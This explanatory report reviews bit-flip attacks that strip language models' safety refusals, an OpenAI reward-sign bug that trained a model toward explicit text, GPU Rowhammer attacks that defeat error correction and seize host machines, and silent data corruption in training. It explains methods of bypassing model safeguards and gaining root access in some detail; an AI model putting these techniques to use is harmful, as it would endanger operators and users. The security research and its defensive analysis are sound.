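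### Did one flip create "artificial bad intelligence"?

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that flipping a single bit can turn a model into "artificial bad intelligence", meaning one that generates harmful content. They searched versions of the Qwen and DeepSeek models for sensitive bits and tested the five bits that seemed most likely to have this effect.

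Yan and colleagues report that 91.2% of samples in this group bypassed the model's safety barriers. But the damaged models answered only about one question in 20 correctly, with a mean accuracy of 0.052, compared with 0.573 after random flips. They describe the result as a comprehensive collapse.

It is unclear whether the 91.2% came from single flips. The abstract and conclusions refer to one bit, but the description of the experiment mentions "500-bit flip units" for each group, repeated five times. If each test involved 500 flips, the result is weak evidence of what one flip can do.

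The scoring raises further doubts. Three "expert agents", apparently AI models, analysed the outputs, debated disagreements and passed them to a final stage for a ruling. Yan and colleagues don't report whether people checked these judgements. They also don't say how often the undamaged models produced harmful content, so we can't tell how much of the 91.2% the flips caused. Given what Coalson and colleagues found, an automated judge might also have counted some broken answers as harmful because they weren't refusals.

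The best-known example is a reply that humans should be exterminated. The prompt, given in the appendix, was a request to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated, although it is described in the abstract as an ordinary query. The undamaged model didn't refuse the request, but rambled about the meaning of extinction. After the attack, the model agreed to explain and gave a readable argument about pollution and the use of resources, which included the false claim that humans were the earliest life on Earth. The example shows a small model going along with a leading question, which isn't evidence that it had acquired a goal of its own.

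With 5% accuracy, such a model would be a poor guide to making a weapon or breaking into a network, but some harm doesn't require accuracy. A model can be dangerous because it's broken, for example if it encourages a desperate person to hurt themselves or recommends a random dose of medicine. The evidence is much more consistent with a badly damaged model that no longer refuses requests than with a capable model that has bad intentions. The models that Coalson and colleagues attacked needed more flips, but they would be far more useful to a criminal.

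### How one reversed sign made a model coherently bad

A single wrong sign has produced fluent bad behaviour, but the sign was in the training software. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described the accident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. People compared samples of text, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. Training then adjusted the language model to raise

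predicted rating − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model has moved from the natural text it originally produced, and β sets how heavily training penalises this.

A programming mistake flipped the sign of the rating. Ziegler and colleagues noted that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. Together, the two flips pushed the model towards the worst-rated text while keeping its language natural. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it whatever the prompt. They were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it finished.

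The accident resembles Yampolskiy's imagined scenario in which a hacker reverses the goal of a program meant to cure cancer. The reversal worked so thoroughly because training applies the objective repeatedly, so every step adjusted the model's weights together towards lower ratings. The rating model also held detailed information about what people disliked, and with its sign reversed, that same detail trained the model to write bad text.

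The sign of a single weight has no such role. If a weight changes from 0.02 to −0.02, one input to one part of the model pushes in the opposite direction. The other weights were trained to work with the original number, and nothing adjusts them to fit the new one. Usually the change is too small to matter. If the weight is important, the mismatch is much more likely to disrupt the model's calculations than to reverse its values, because no single weight stores those values.

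In PrisonBreak, a few flips caused coherent bad behaviour without any retraining. Unlike random flips, these were found by a search, in which Coalson and colleagues tested candidates for their effect on both harmful and ordinary answers. Finding 25 suitable bits in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took about nine days on one GPU. Training produced the bad behaviour in the OpenAI accident, whereas here it came from the search combined with the model's existing abilities.

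A memory error could in principle reverse the sign of a reward during training too. An error in the reward for one piece of text would affect only a tiny part of the training. To repeat the OpenAI accident, the error would have to hit an instruction or a stored number that the software reuses at every step.

### What the attacker has to know, and what worked in real memory

Most of these attacks require a copy of the victim's weights, so that the attacker can search in advance for bits to flip. Some teams also tried to flip the bits in real memory using Rowhammer, which disturbs one row of memory by repeatedly accessing rows near it.

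| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | Flips in real memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent mistakes (Xu and colleagues) | Architecture and weights | None reported |
| Chosen answers (Guo and colleagues) | Architecture and weights | Described for DDR3, an older type of main memory, but without separate results |
| Image backdoors (Li and colleagues) | Weights | Demonstrated in DDR3 |
| Removed refusals (Coalson and colleagues) | Architecture and weights, or those of a closely related model | Demonstrated in GPU memory, with five language models |
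| "Artificial bad intelligence" (Yan and colleagues) | The weight file | Claimed for a language model with 1.5 billion weights |

Attackers may not need to steal these weights, because flipping the same bits often makes related models harmful too, as Wang and colleagues found with vision-language models. Coalson and colleagues searched for harmful bits in an earlier training stage of Tulu 3, then flipped the same bits in the finished model. This raised the share of prompts that got harmful responses from 8% to 70%. Flips chosen in Vicuna, which other developers had built from Llama 2, raised the share in the safety-trained version of Llama 2 from 1% to 49%.

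Almalky and colleagues go further, claiming that an attacker only needs to know the architecture, because a public model with the same design can reveal which positions to target. Knowing the architecture may be enough to break a model or force it to give one fixed label, but it doesn't seem to be enough to remove refusals. Coalson and colleagues applied bit flips chosen for one version of Vicuna to another that had the same architecture but a separately trained base model. The rate of harmful responses was 19.5%, barely above the undamaged model's 18.2%. A company that trains its own model and keeps the weights secret is therefore much harder to attack in this way.

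An attacker who has identified the right weights may still be unable to flip the right bits. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports the first complete Rowhammer backdoor attack on real hardware, against an image classifier, and argues that earlier proposals were too optimistic about which bits an attacker could reach. *ROBBIN* (2026) makes a similar criticism of more recent attacks, including OneFlip. The bits that can be flipped differ from one memory chip to another, so a backdoor that works on one machine may fail on another.

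Two of the table's entries are less certain than the others. The DDR3 machine that Guo and colleagues used had 8 gigabytes of memory, but even their smallest model takes about 16 gigabytes in BF16, so it's unclear how much of the attack they carried out on that machine. Yan and colleagues report hitting their target bits every time, in as little as 32 seconds, but they also list 61,684 flips in a test with only one target bit. A bit flipped by Rowhammer normally stays flipped until something rewrites it, so it's unclear what they counted.

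Coalson and colleagues have the strongest evidence from real hardware that chosen bit flips can make a language model harmful without breaking it. They attacked five models on an Nvidia A6000, a professional graphics card, and made every flip physically. After 19 to 25 flips, the models gave harmful responses to between 69% and 91% of the prompts, and their general accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average. The attack required the attacker's program to share the card with the model and the card's error correction to be off.

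## Can an attacker flip bits in an AI machine's memory?

Coalson and colleagues flipped bits in language models on a graphics card (GPU) by running a program that had no permission to touch the models' memory. The technique, Rowhammer, has worked on ordinary computers for more than a decade and on separate graphics cards since 2025. Nvidia, which makes most GPUs for AI, told customers to turn on error correction. Error correction stopped the first attacks, but in August 2026 researchers published a stronger one that got past it.

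### How reading one row changes another

GPUs and ordinary computers keep their working data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and tens of thousands of rows make up a bank. On a graphics card, a row typically holds one or two kilobytes, enough for 500 to 1,000 16-bit weights. Before a program can read any part of a row, the memory has to activate the row, which copies all of it into a buffer that all the rows in the bank share.

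Charge leaks out of the cells, so the hardware has to refresh every row regularly by restoring its charge. In GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, it does this at least once every 32 milliseconds.

Every activation also makes cells in nearby rows leak charge a little faster. In normal use, the next refresh comes long before this matters. But if a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row may lose enough charge to flip its bit. The program only reads its own memory, so the checks that keep programs out of each other's data don't stop it.

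Newer memory chips need less hammering before a bit flips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first flip took 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power type for phones.

Memory makers responded with Target Row Refresh. The chip samples the rows that programs activate and gives an extra refresh to the neighbours of rows that appear often in the sample. But it can track only a few rows at once (16 on one Nvidia card), so attackers activate many decoy rows along with the row that does the damage, to push that row off the chip's list.

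Rowhammer attacks on main memory have become very effective. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Blacksmith attack flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte of DDR4, and that other teams have got past error correction in DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5. These attacks could damage a model's weights on their way to the GPU, but not once the weights were in the GPU's own memory. Until 2025, nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on a separate graphics card.

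### What the attacker needs

GPUHammer and its successors all require the attacker to run their own code on the GPU, so sending prompts to a chatbot isn't enough. The attacker needs ordinary permission to run programs, but not an administrator's password. Cloud companies sometimes let several customers take turns on one GPU, so an attacker can rent a share and hammer memory rows next to those holding another customer's model. A company that has a GPU to itself is still at risk if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded package.

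The victim's data also have to be stored in memory cells that the attacker can flip. These weak cells differ from chip to chip, so the attacker first hammers their own memory and notes which bits change. They then free that piece of memory and try to get the system to store the victim's data there, a technique called memory massaging. It can work because GPU software often allocates memory in a predictable order.

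Before GPUThor, the attacker also needed the card's error correction to be off. According to GPUHammer, Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers turn it off. The provider that rented three cards to the GPUThor team left error correction off by default and gave the team no way to turn it on.

### The first flips on a graphics card

Lin and colleagues overcame two obstacles to hammering GPU memory. The memory takes about four times as long to respond as a CPU's, which limits how fast a simple program can hammer a row, and Nvidia doesn't publish which addresses share a bank. They worked out the layout from small differences in response time, and made up for the slow memory by having many parts of the GPU hammer at once. This brought them close to the limit of about 500,000 activations of a bank between refreshes.

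Researchers tested a Rowhammer attack on four banks, about half a gigabyte in total, of an RTX A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory. They flipped eight bits, at least one in each bank. Some flips could hit the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight. A single flip of that kind lowered the accuracy of each of five well-known image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*, from Tom's Hardware, gives an example in which accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

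Eight flips in half a gigabyte is about one bit in 500 million. That is enough to ruin a floating-point model, because flipping the top exponent bit in any of many different weights can do it. An attacker who needs to flip one particular bit is much less likely to succeed.

### From a damaged model to control of the machine

In April 2026, three teams published more ambitious attacks, named GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, which corrupt the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. According to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*, the teams worked independently and their targets included the RTX 3060, a consumer card.

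A page table lists which piece of physical memory each of a program's addresses refers to. A program can only reach the memory listed in its own entries, and it normally can't edit those entries. The attacker gets the system to store some of the attacker's entries in a weak row, then hammers the neighbouring row until one entry points somewhere else. If that place holds more page-table entries, the attacker's program can edit them and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory, including other customers' models.

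Entries can also point to the computer's main memory. An attacker who can write there can change the operating system's records and gain root access, which means full control of the host machine.

Nvidia's driver normally keeps page tables in a region where Rowhammer can't flip bits. *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) explains that the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks get around this by first steering the tables into unprotected memory.

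The host can also be protected by an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host only with the IOMMU off, which is a common default on Ubuntu Linux. GPUBreach worked with it on. The GPU still has to exchange some data with its driver, so the IOMMU leaves certain buffers open to both. GPUBreach corrupts data in these buffers, which makes the driver write to memory outside them, at locations the attacker chooses. The IOMMU doesn't block these writes because the driver runs on the CPU with high privileges.

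The table gives the number of bit flips each team found on the A6000, as listed in *GPUThor*. All four attacks failed when error correction was on.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Result | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers | Made no difference |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | On |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | Off |

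TechRadar reports 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, not the 95 used for this table. Either way, GeForge took over the host with far fewer flips than GDDRHammer. An attacker needs only one flip in a suitable bit to corrupt a page table. About two in five bits of a page-table entry are suitable, and the attacker can fill a weak row with copies of such entries.

Page-table attacks are also a greater threat to AI models than direct attacks on the weights, because they can give the attacker root access. Someone with root access can change the weights however they like, not just flip the bits that Rowhammer can reach. They can also replace the software that serves the model and read users' questions.

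### Why error correction repairs one flip but can miss three

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual scheme is SECDED (single error correction, double error detection). A small extended Hamming code shows how it works.

Suppose the memory has to protect four data bits, 1011. It stores eight bits, with the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The hardware sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

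- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- the whole set: all eight positions

For the data 1011, the stored bits are 01100110. When the hardware reads them back, it counts the ones in each group again. Each of the first seven positions belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it, so position 5 is in groups 1 and 4. If the bit there flips, the counts for those two groups become odd, and the hardware adds 1 and 4 to find the position to repair.

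| Flipped positions | Bits as read | Odd groups | Ones in the whole set | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | Nothing |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 5 back and recovers 1011 |
| 3 and 5 | 01001110 | 2 and 4 | Even | Reports an error that it can't repair |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 11001110 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 7 and returns 0110 |

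With two flips, adding the odd groups gives position 6, which is undamaged. But the whole set contains an even number of ones, which can't happen after a single flip, so the hardware reports the error instead of attempting a repair. Three flips make the number of ones odd again and look exactly like a single flip in position 7. The hardware therefore flips a fourth bit, records a successful repair and passes the wrong data to the program.

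Nvidia doesn't publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues hammered a card with error correction on and inferred that every 16 bytes of data, enough for eight FP16 weights, have eight check bits. A complete SECDED code would need at least nine, so some details of the real design remain unclear. But when three bits flipped, the card behaved like the small example. It counted the error as corrected and flipped a fourth bit.

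### GPUThor: many more flips

The early GPU attacks produced so few flips that three almost never landed in the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues, who include all three GPUHammer researchers, found that flips were rare because the earlier patterns activated the damaging row only as often as each decoy. The damaging row got about 17,000 activations between refreshes, enough to flip only the weakest cells, which needed between 12,300 and 15,800 on the cards the team tested.

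On CPUs, attackers had solved this problem by activating the damaging row more often than the decoys. A GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one activation, which cancels the extra hammering. The team found a way to prevent the merging, and also discovered that the chip's countermeasure acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which allowed more hammering. The resulting attack, GPUThor, activates the damaging row up to 110,000 times between refreshes.

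The team tested four Nvidia workstation cards from the same generation, with error correction off. They hammered four memory banks on each card, for one day per bank. This covered only 1 to 2% of each card's memory, so the figures per gigabyte are extrapolations. The last two columns give the number of 16-byte blocks in which two or three bits flipped.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's pattern | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
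|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

The abstract's claim of up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks compares the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on an A6000. On the same card, the new attack caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. With error correction off, it cut the time to take over a machine with an A6000 from about 22 hours to about one minute.

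It also makes direct attacks on weights more practical on unprotected cards. On the A6000, about one bit in 75,000 can be flipped, compared with one in 500 million with GPUHammer. An attacker who needs to flip a particular bit of a particular weight would therefore have many more memory locations in which to place that weight.

The team counted the 387 double flips and two triple flips with error correction off, so they show what error correction would have had to handle. The team could turn it on only for the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports that the flips occurred with error correction on, and that the attack gained root access on all four cards in that state.

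### What happened with error correction on

On the A6000, four banks produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, about one per hour of hammering. They also produced one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the hardware changed a fourth.

A detected error is enough to disrupt a service because, on these cards, it stops every program and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. A separate study of GPU servers found that recovery took 0.3 hours on average. Lin and colleagues calculate that, with that recovery time, an attacker could keep a server down for about 5.5 hours a day. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports a lower error rate, with 11 such errors on one bank in a day.

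The card also replaces a row with a spare after a detected error, but each bank has only eight spares. On the ninth error, the card sets a flag that makes it eligible for return as defective, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a free replacement. The A6000 set this flag within 18 hours.

The team also gained root access in two ways with error correction on. The silent error was the more useful of the two. The hardware treated it as repaired, so the attacker's program kept running with a corrupted page table. The team could then use GPUBreach to take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

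The other way used detected errors. After the hardware detects an error, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on the card, and during that time a program can still use the corrupted page table. The team gave their program root access in less than a tenth of that time, and the program kept this access after the GPU stopped. This worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

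Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The team had the card to themselves, so they didn't show that the attack would work against a shared card with error correction on. The more powerful version also relied on one silent error on one card. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, because it had far more double and triple flips, but nobody has tested that card with error correction on.

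Error correction still makes it hard to alter a model's weights by hammering alone. To change weights without raising an alarm, the attacker needs at least three flips in the same 16 bytes and has to accept any further bit that the hardware changes. PrisonBreak needed 19 to 25 chosen flips on its A6000. GPUThor didn't attempt anything similar with error correction on, and one silent error in four banks would give such an attack very few usable flips. An attacker would do better to take over the host first.

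### Nvidia's advice and what it costs

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on system-level ECC, The Hacker News reported in *GPUHammer* (2025). ECC slows a GPU by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory, or three of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. That is a significant loss for a company that rents out GPUs or runs models that barely fit in memory. Some cards from Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell generations have another kind of error correction inside the memory chips, which turns on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

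The advice was sound for the attacks known in 2025. Nvidia updated it on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor team published its paper. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers, summarises the new guidance:

- turn on both system-level ECC and the IOMMU
- watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows
- review which users share a GPU
- use data-centre products where security matters more

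A new driver can't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

The experiments only partly support Nvidia's claim that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The IOMMU stopped the attacks that wrote directly to main memory, including the version of GPUThor that used detected errors, but it didn't stop GPUBreach or the version of GPUThor that used a silent error. It also doesn't protect data on the GPU itself, so an attacker who controls the page tables can change a model's weights on the card without touching main memory.

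Monitoring corrected errors can help, because the search for weak bits produces many of them. But on the A6000, the counter for corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stopped rising. Silent errors, the most dangerous kind, don't cause the card to replace a row, so an operator who watches only for replacements would miss them.

The Hacker News reports that the researchers also recommend restricting untrusted code and not sharing a GPU between customers. Keeping attackers off the card is the most reliable of these measures, since every known GPU attack has to run on it. But this is expensive for cloud companies that make money by dividing up their cards, and it doesn't help a customer whose own software is malicious.

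A lasting solution probably needs new memory hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes that can repair several flips, or chips that count each row's activations and refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Stronger codes would take up more memory and slow the card further, and nobody has measured the overhead of either defence on a GPU.

### Which cards are vulnerable?

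The main AI chips in data centres mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. HBM stacks several layers of DRAM, and there is little evidence on whether an attacker can flip bits in it. The table combines the tests in *GPUThor* with the RTX 3060 result that TechRadar reported and a statement by Nvidia in The Next Web.

| Memory | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips |
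| GDDR6 | A10, RTX 3080 Mobile, L4, L40 and newer RTX workstation cards | No flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips |
| HBM2 | A30 | No flips |
| HBM2e | Cards that Nvidia tested | No flips, according to Nvidia |
| HBM3, HBM3e, GDDR7 | None in the GPUThor tests | Unknown |

The Next Web adds that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but their list of tested cards includes none with that memory.

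A card that showed no flips may still be vulnerable. The team tried GPUThor on only one gigabyte of each card, with a pattern designed around the countermeasure in the vulnerable cards. A different countermeasure might need a different pattern. The memory type alone doesn't explain the results, because the A10 belongs to the same generation as the A6000 and also uses GDDR6.

HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* reports that researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not far above the threshold of the vulnerable GDDR6 cards. It is still not known how a program on a GPU could get past the chip's defences. HBM3 and GDDR7 also have error correction inside the chip, but attacks on DDR5 main memory have succeeded despite a similar feature.

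If an attacker did find a way to flip bits in HBM, newer data-centre cards would make it harder to shut down other customers' work. Nvidia's server GPUs from the A100 onwards can usually limit a detected error to the program that triggered it. But these cards still use SECDED, and Lin and colleagues expect that triple flips could lead to root access, though they haven't produced any flips on an A100.

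Researchers ran all the published GPU attacks on machines they owned or rented, and there seem to be no public reports of criminals using such an attack. The GPUThor team scheduled its code for release on 15 November 2026. The GPUBreach code is already public, so an attacker who finds a vulnerable card with error correction off could use it now.

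## What happens when hardware computes wrong answers without warning?

A defective chip can damage a model even without an attacker or a memory fault. It may multiply two correct numbers and produce the wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). It is a particular concern in training, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, because one chip's mistake can cause a lasting change in the weights.

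### Why a chip miscalculates

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a processor can acquire a permanent fault. Factory tests can miss a defect, a weak part can pass the tests and fail soon afterwards, or the chip can wear out as current and heat slowly change its transistors and wiring.

Some of these faults fix one point in a circuit at 0 or 1, whatever the input. Others delay signals, which have to arrive before the processor's next clock tick. If a worn transistor makes a signal late, the next part of the circuit may pick up the wrong value. Whether the signal arrives in time depends on voltage, clock speed and temperature, so a chip with a permanent fault may still do the same calculation correctly most of the time.

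Radiation can also cause transient faults, in which a particle disrupts a single calculation without damaging the chip. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, say that silent data corruption (SDC) from such faults is comparatively rare on the ground but may matter more if companies put data centres in space, as some propose.

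Error-correcting memory doesn't catch wrong calculations, because its check bits only show whether data have changed since the memory stored them. If a chip calculates 3 × 4 as 13, the memory stores 13 with the correct check bits for 13, so the check finds no error when a program reads the number back.

Other warning signs can be missing too. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The GPUs' memory-error counts were unrelated to their wrong results, and their temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

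### How often it happens

Studies of silent data corruption (SDC) in AI often cite two papers from 2021, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* from Meta and *Cores That Don't Count* from Google. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), this early work linked the errors to particular devices, whose defects appeared only at certain temperatures or levels of use. Unlike a stray particle, which is unlikely to hit the same circuit twice, a defective device can keep corrupting whatever runs on it.

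Large training runs then made silent data corruption (SDC) harder to ignore. In its report on Llama 3, cited by Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to SDC. That was about 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Google estimated that SDC affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

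Hardware errors don't always interrupt training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours, the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs running for almost five months. It reports 18 confirmed incidents on 13 GPUs, or about one every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, so counting only failures would have missed the other 15.

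The true number could be even higher, because the monitoring checked only some calculations and other tests found one more faulty GPU that it had missed. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from GPUs that later repeated their errors, which suggests permanent faults rather than radiation.

Defects can appear at any age. In Zheng and colleagues' records, tests before deployment caught a quarter of the confirmed cases. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, a further 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

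### Why engineers blame the software first

A calculation error can crash a program at a later step. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU miscalculated a remainder while processing token numbers. This produced a token number outside the model's vocabulary, and the program crashed a few lines later when it tried to look up that token. The code that crashed was correct, so the error message pointed engineers to the wrong place.

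In another case, the problem showed up in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The loss jumped in six runs, at different steps, while the other four ran normally. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. Zheng and colleagues say that staff often spend days or weeks ruling out software before concluding that the hardware is at fault.

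Some faults cause errors only under specific conditions. Four of the GPUs tested multiplied matrices correctly in BF16 and FP16 but made mistakes in other number formats. On some GPUs, errors appeared only when the inputs fell within a certain range.

Identical inputs don't always reproduce an error. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct answer was about −8.6 × 10^20, and they saw only three kinds of wrong answer: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

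### What real faulty machines did to models

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption (SDC). They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both with the same data. They also fixed the order of all calculations, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. Any two healthy servers then gave bit-for-bit identical results, so every difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

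They first measured errors in single parts of a layer, copying the correct values onto the faulty server after each part so that mistakes couldn't build up. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of its attention outputs wrong on average, while several others got fewer than one in 100 million wrong. Individual errors were sometimes more than 100 times as large as the correct value.

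Over a whole training step, however, the effect was small. The difference between the faulty and correct gradients was never more than 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

When Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the faulty servers, the loss stayed almost identical to that of healthy servers, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy servers' weights. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model drifted too. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although some servers made far more errors than others. The researchers concluded that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the optimization problem then determines how far the paths diverge.

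Hardware errors that change the course of training don't necessarily make the resulting model worse. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as those from a sound server. Their answers differed from the sound server's results no more than those of a model trained on a sound server with the data in a different order.

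The exception was the model from one faulty server, which scored 0% on the reading-comprehension set CosmosQA, compared with 90.8% for the model from a sound server. The faulty server's model had a jump in loss near the end of training, leaving too little time to recover. The same server produced models with normal scores on two other question sets. Jumps on other servers came earlier and did little lasting harm.

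These experiments could exaggerate the risk, because each model trained entirely on faulty hardware, whereas in a large job one bad server works alongside thousands of good ones. They could also understate it, because the training runs were short and the models were small by current standards. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was to begin with.

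### Permanent faults in thousands of simulated runs

Defective servers are scarce, and researchers can't choose where the faults in them occur. Tyagi and colleagues therefore simulated permanent faults in a detailed design model of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training two small language models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, from scratch. They completed 7,664 training runs.

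The table shows the smaller model's results in three number formats, including FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. "Normal" means the finished model's perplexity was within 1% of its value without faults.

| Format | Normal | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the FP8 runs that finished had very similar perplexity, but FP8 runs also crashed most often. An operator might still prefer FP8, since a crash at least reveals that something is wrong. The researchers attribute the extra crashes in BF16 and FP8 to a narrower range of possible values, but this can't explain the crashes in BF16, which has a much wider range than FP16.

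The researchers chose how often each fault occurred, so the percentages don't predict how often real training runs would fail. Faults in 1% of training steps or fewer had no clear effect on perplexity, but damage appeared at 5% and above. Faults that began early in training did more harm than those that began later.

The loss followed four patterns. In some runs it jumped and recovered, in others it jumped and kept getting worse, in others it settled too high without any alarm, and in the rest it looked normal while the weights drifted. The researchers gave some of the larger models two language tests, and even the models whose loss recovered or looked normal scored lower than models trained without faults.

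Many training programs skip an update if the loss becomes "not a number" (NaN) or infinite. This check prevented many crashes, but it couldn't detect errors that produced ordinary-looking numbers. Some FP16 models finished with perplexity several times the normal value even with the check on.

### Which bits and which stages matter?

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues compared the two by training a model with 60 million weights on one GPU for 1,000 steps. In a random tenth of the steps, they flipped one bit in the inputs to matrix multiplications and restored it immediately afterwards.

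Flipping any of the top three exponent bits of a BF16 number led to NaN values, and flipping either of the next two raised the final loss. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit had no noticeable effect, which fits the earlier experiments on finished models.

Nearly all the harm to the final loss came from errors in the backward pass. Some of these errors raised the size of the gradient from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10^19. Errors in the forward pass sometimes made the loss jump briefly. Even so, the weights ended up different from those of the fault-free model in every run.

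In Tyagi and colleagues' runs, by contrast, errors in the forward pass were among the most harmful. About 60% of runs crashed when frequent errors hit either the forward results or the gradients passed between layers. Errors in the gradients for the weights did little damage, partly because the software averages those gradients across all 16 GPUs. The two studies' results differ on the forward pass, perhaps because Tyagi and colleagues corrupted whole patterns of values at a time and made some faults recur at every step.

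### Errors that fade and errors that last

*TrainSDC* offers another explanation for why forward errors can look harmless. Its experiments used two models, with 124 and 135 million weights, and corrupted 100,000 numbers on one GPU in 1% of the training steps. They measured the largest jump in the loss and the difference in loss that remained at the end of training.

The most important distinction was between errors in two kinds of numbers used in attention, the part of a layer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Queries and keys determine how much each earlier token counts, while values carry the information. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left some of the largest differences at the end of training.

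Errors in queries and keys have this effect because the model converts their scores into shares that add up to 1. Even an enormous error in a score can't make a share larger than 1, so the output stays at a normal size and the loss barely changes. But the model has used the wrong words to compute that output, and training adjusts the weights based on it. The location of an error mattered much less in the backward pass.

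The proposed repair method has three parts:

- The software calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It checks whether the numbers passing through a layer grow much more on one GPU than on the others.
- It scales up the gradients, as described earlier, multiplying them by 2^15 during the backward pass and dividing by the same amount before changing the weights.

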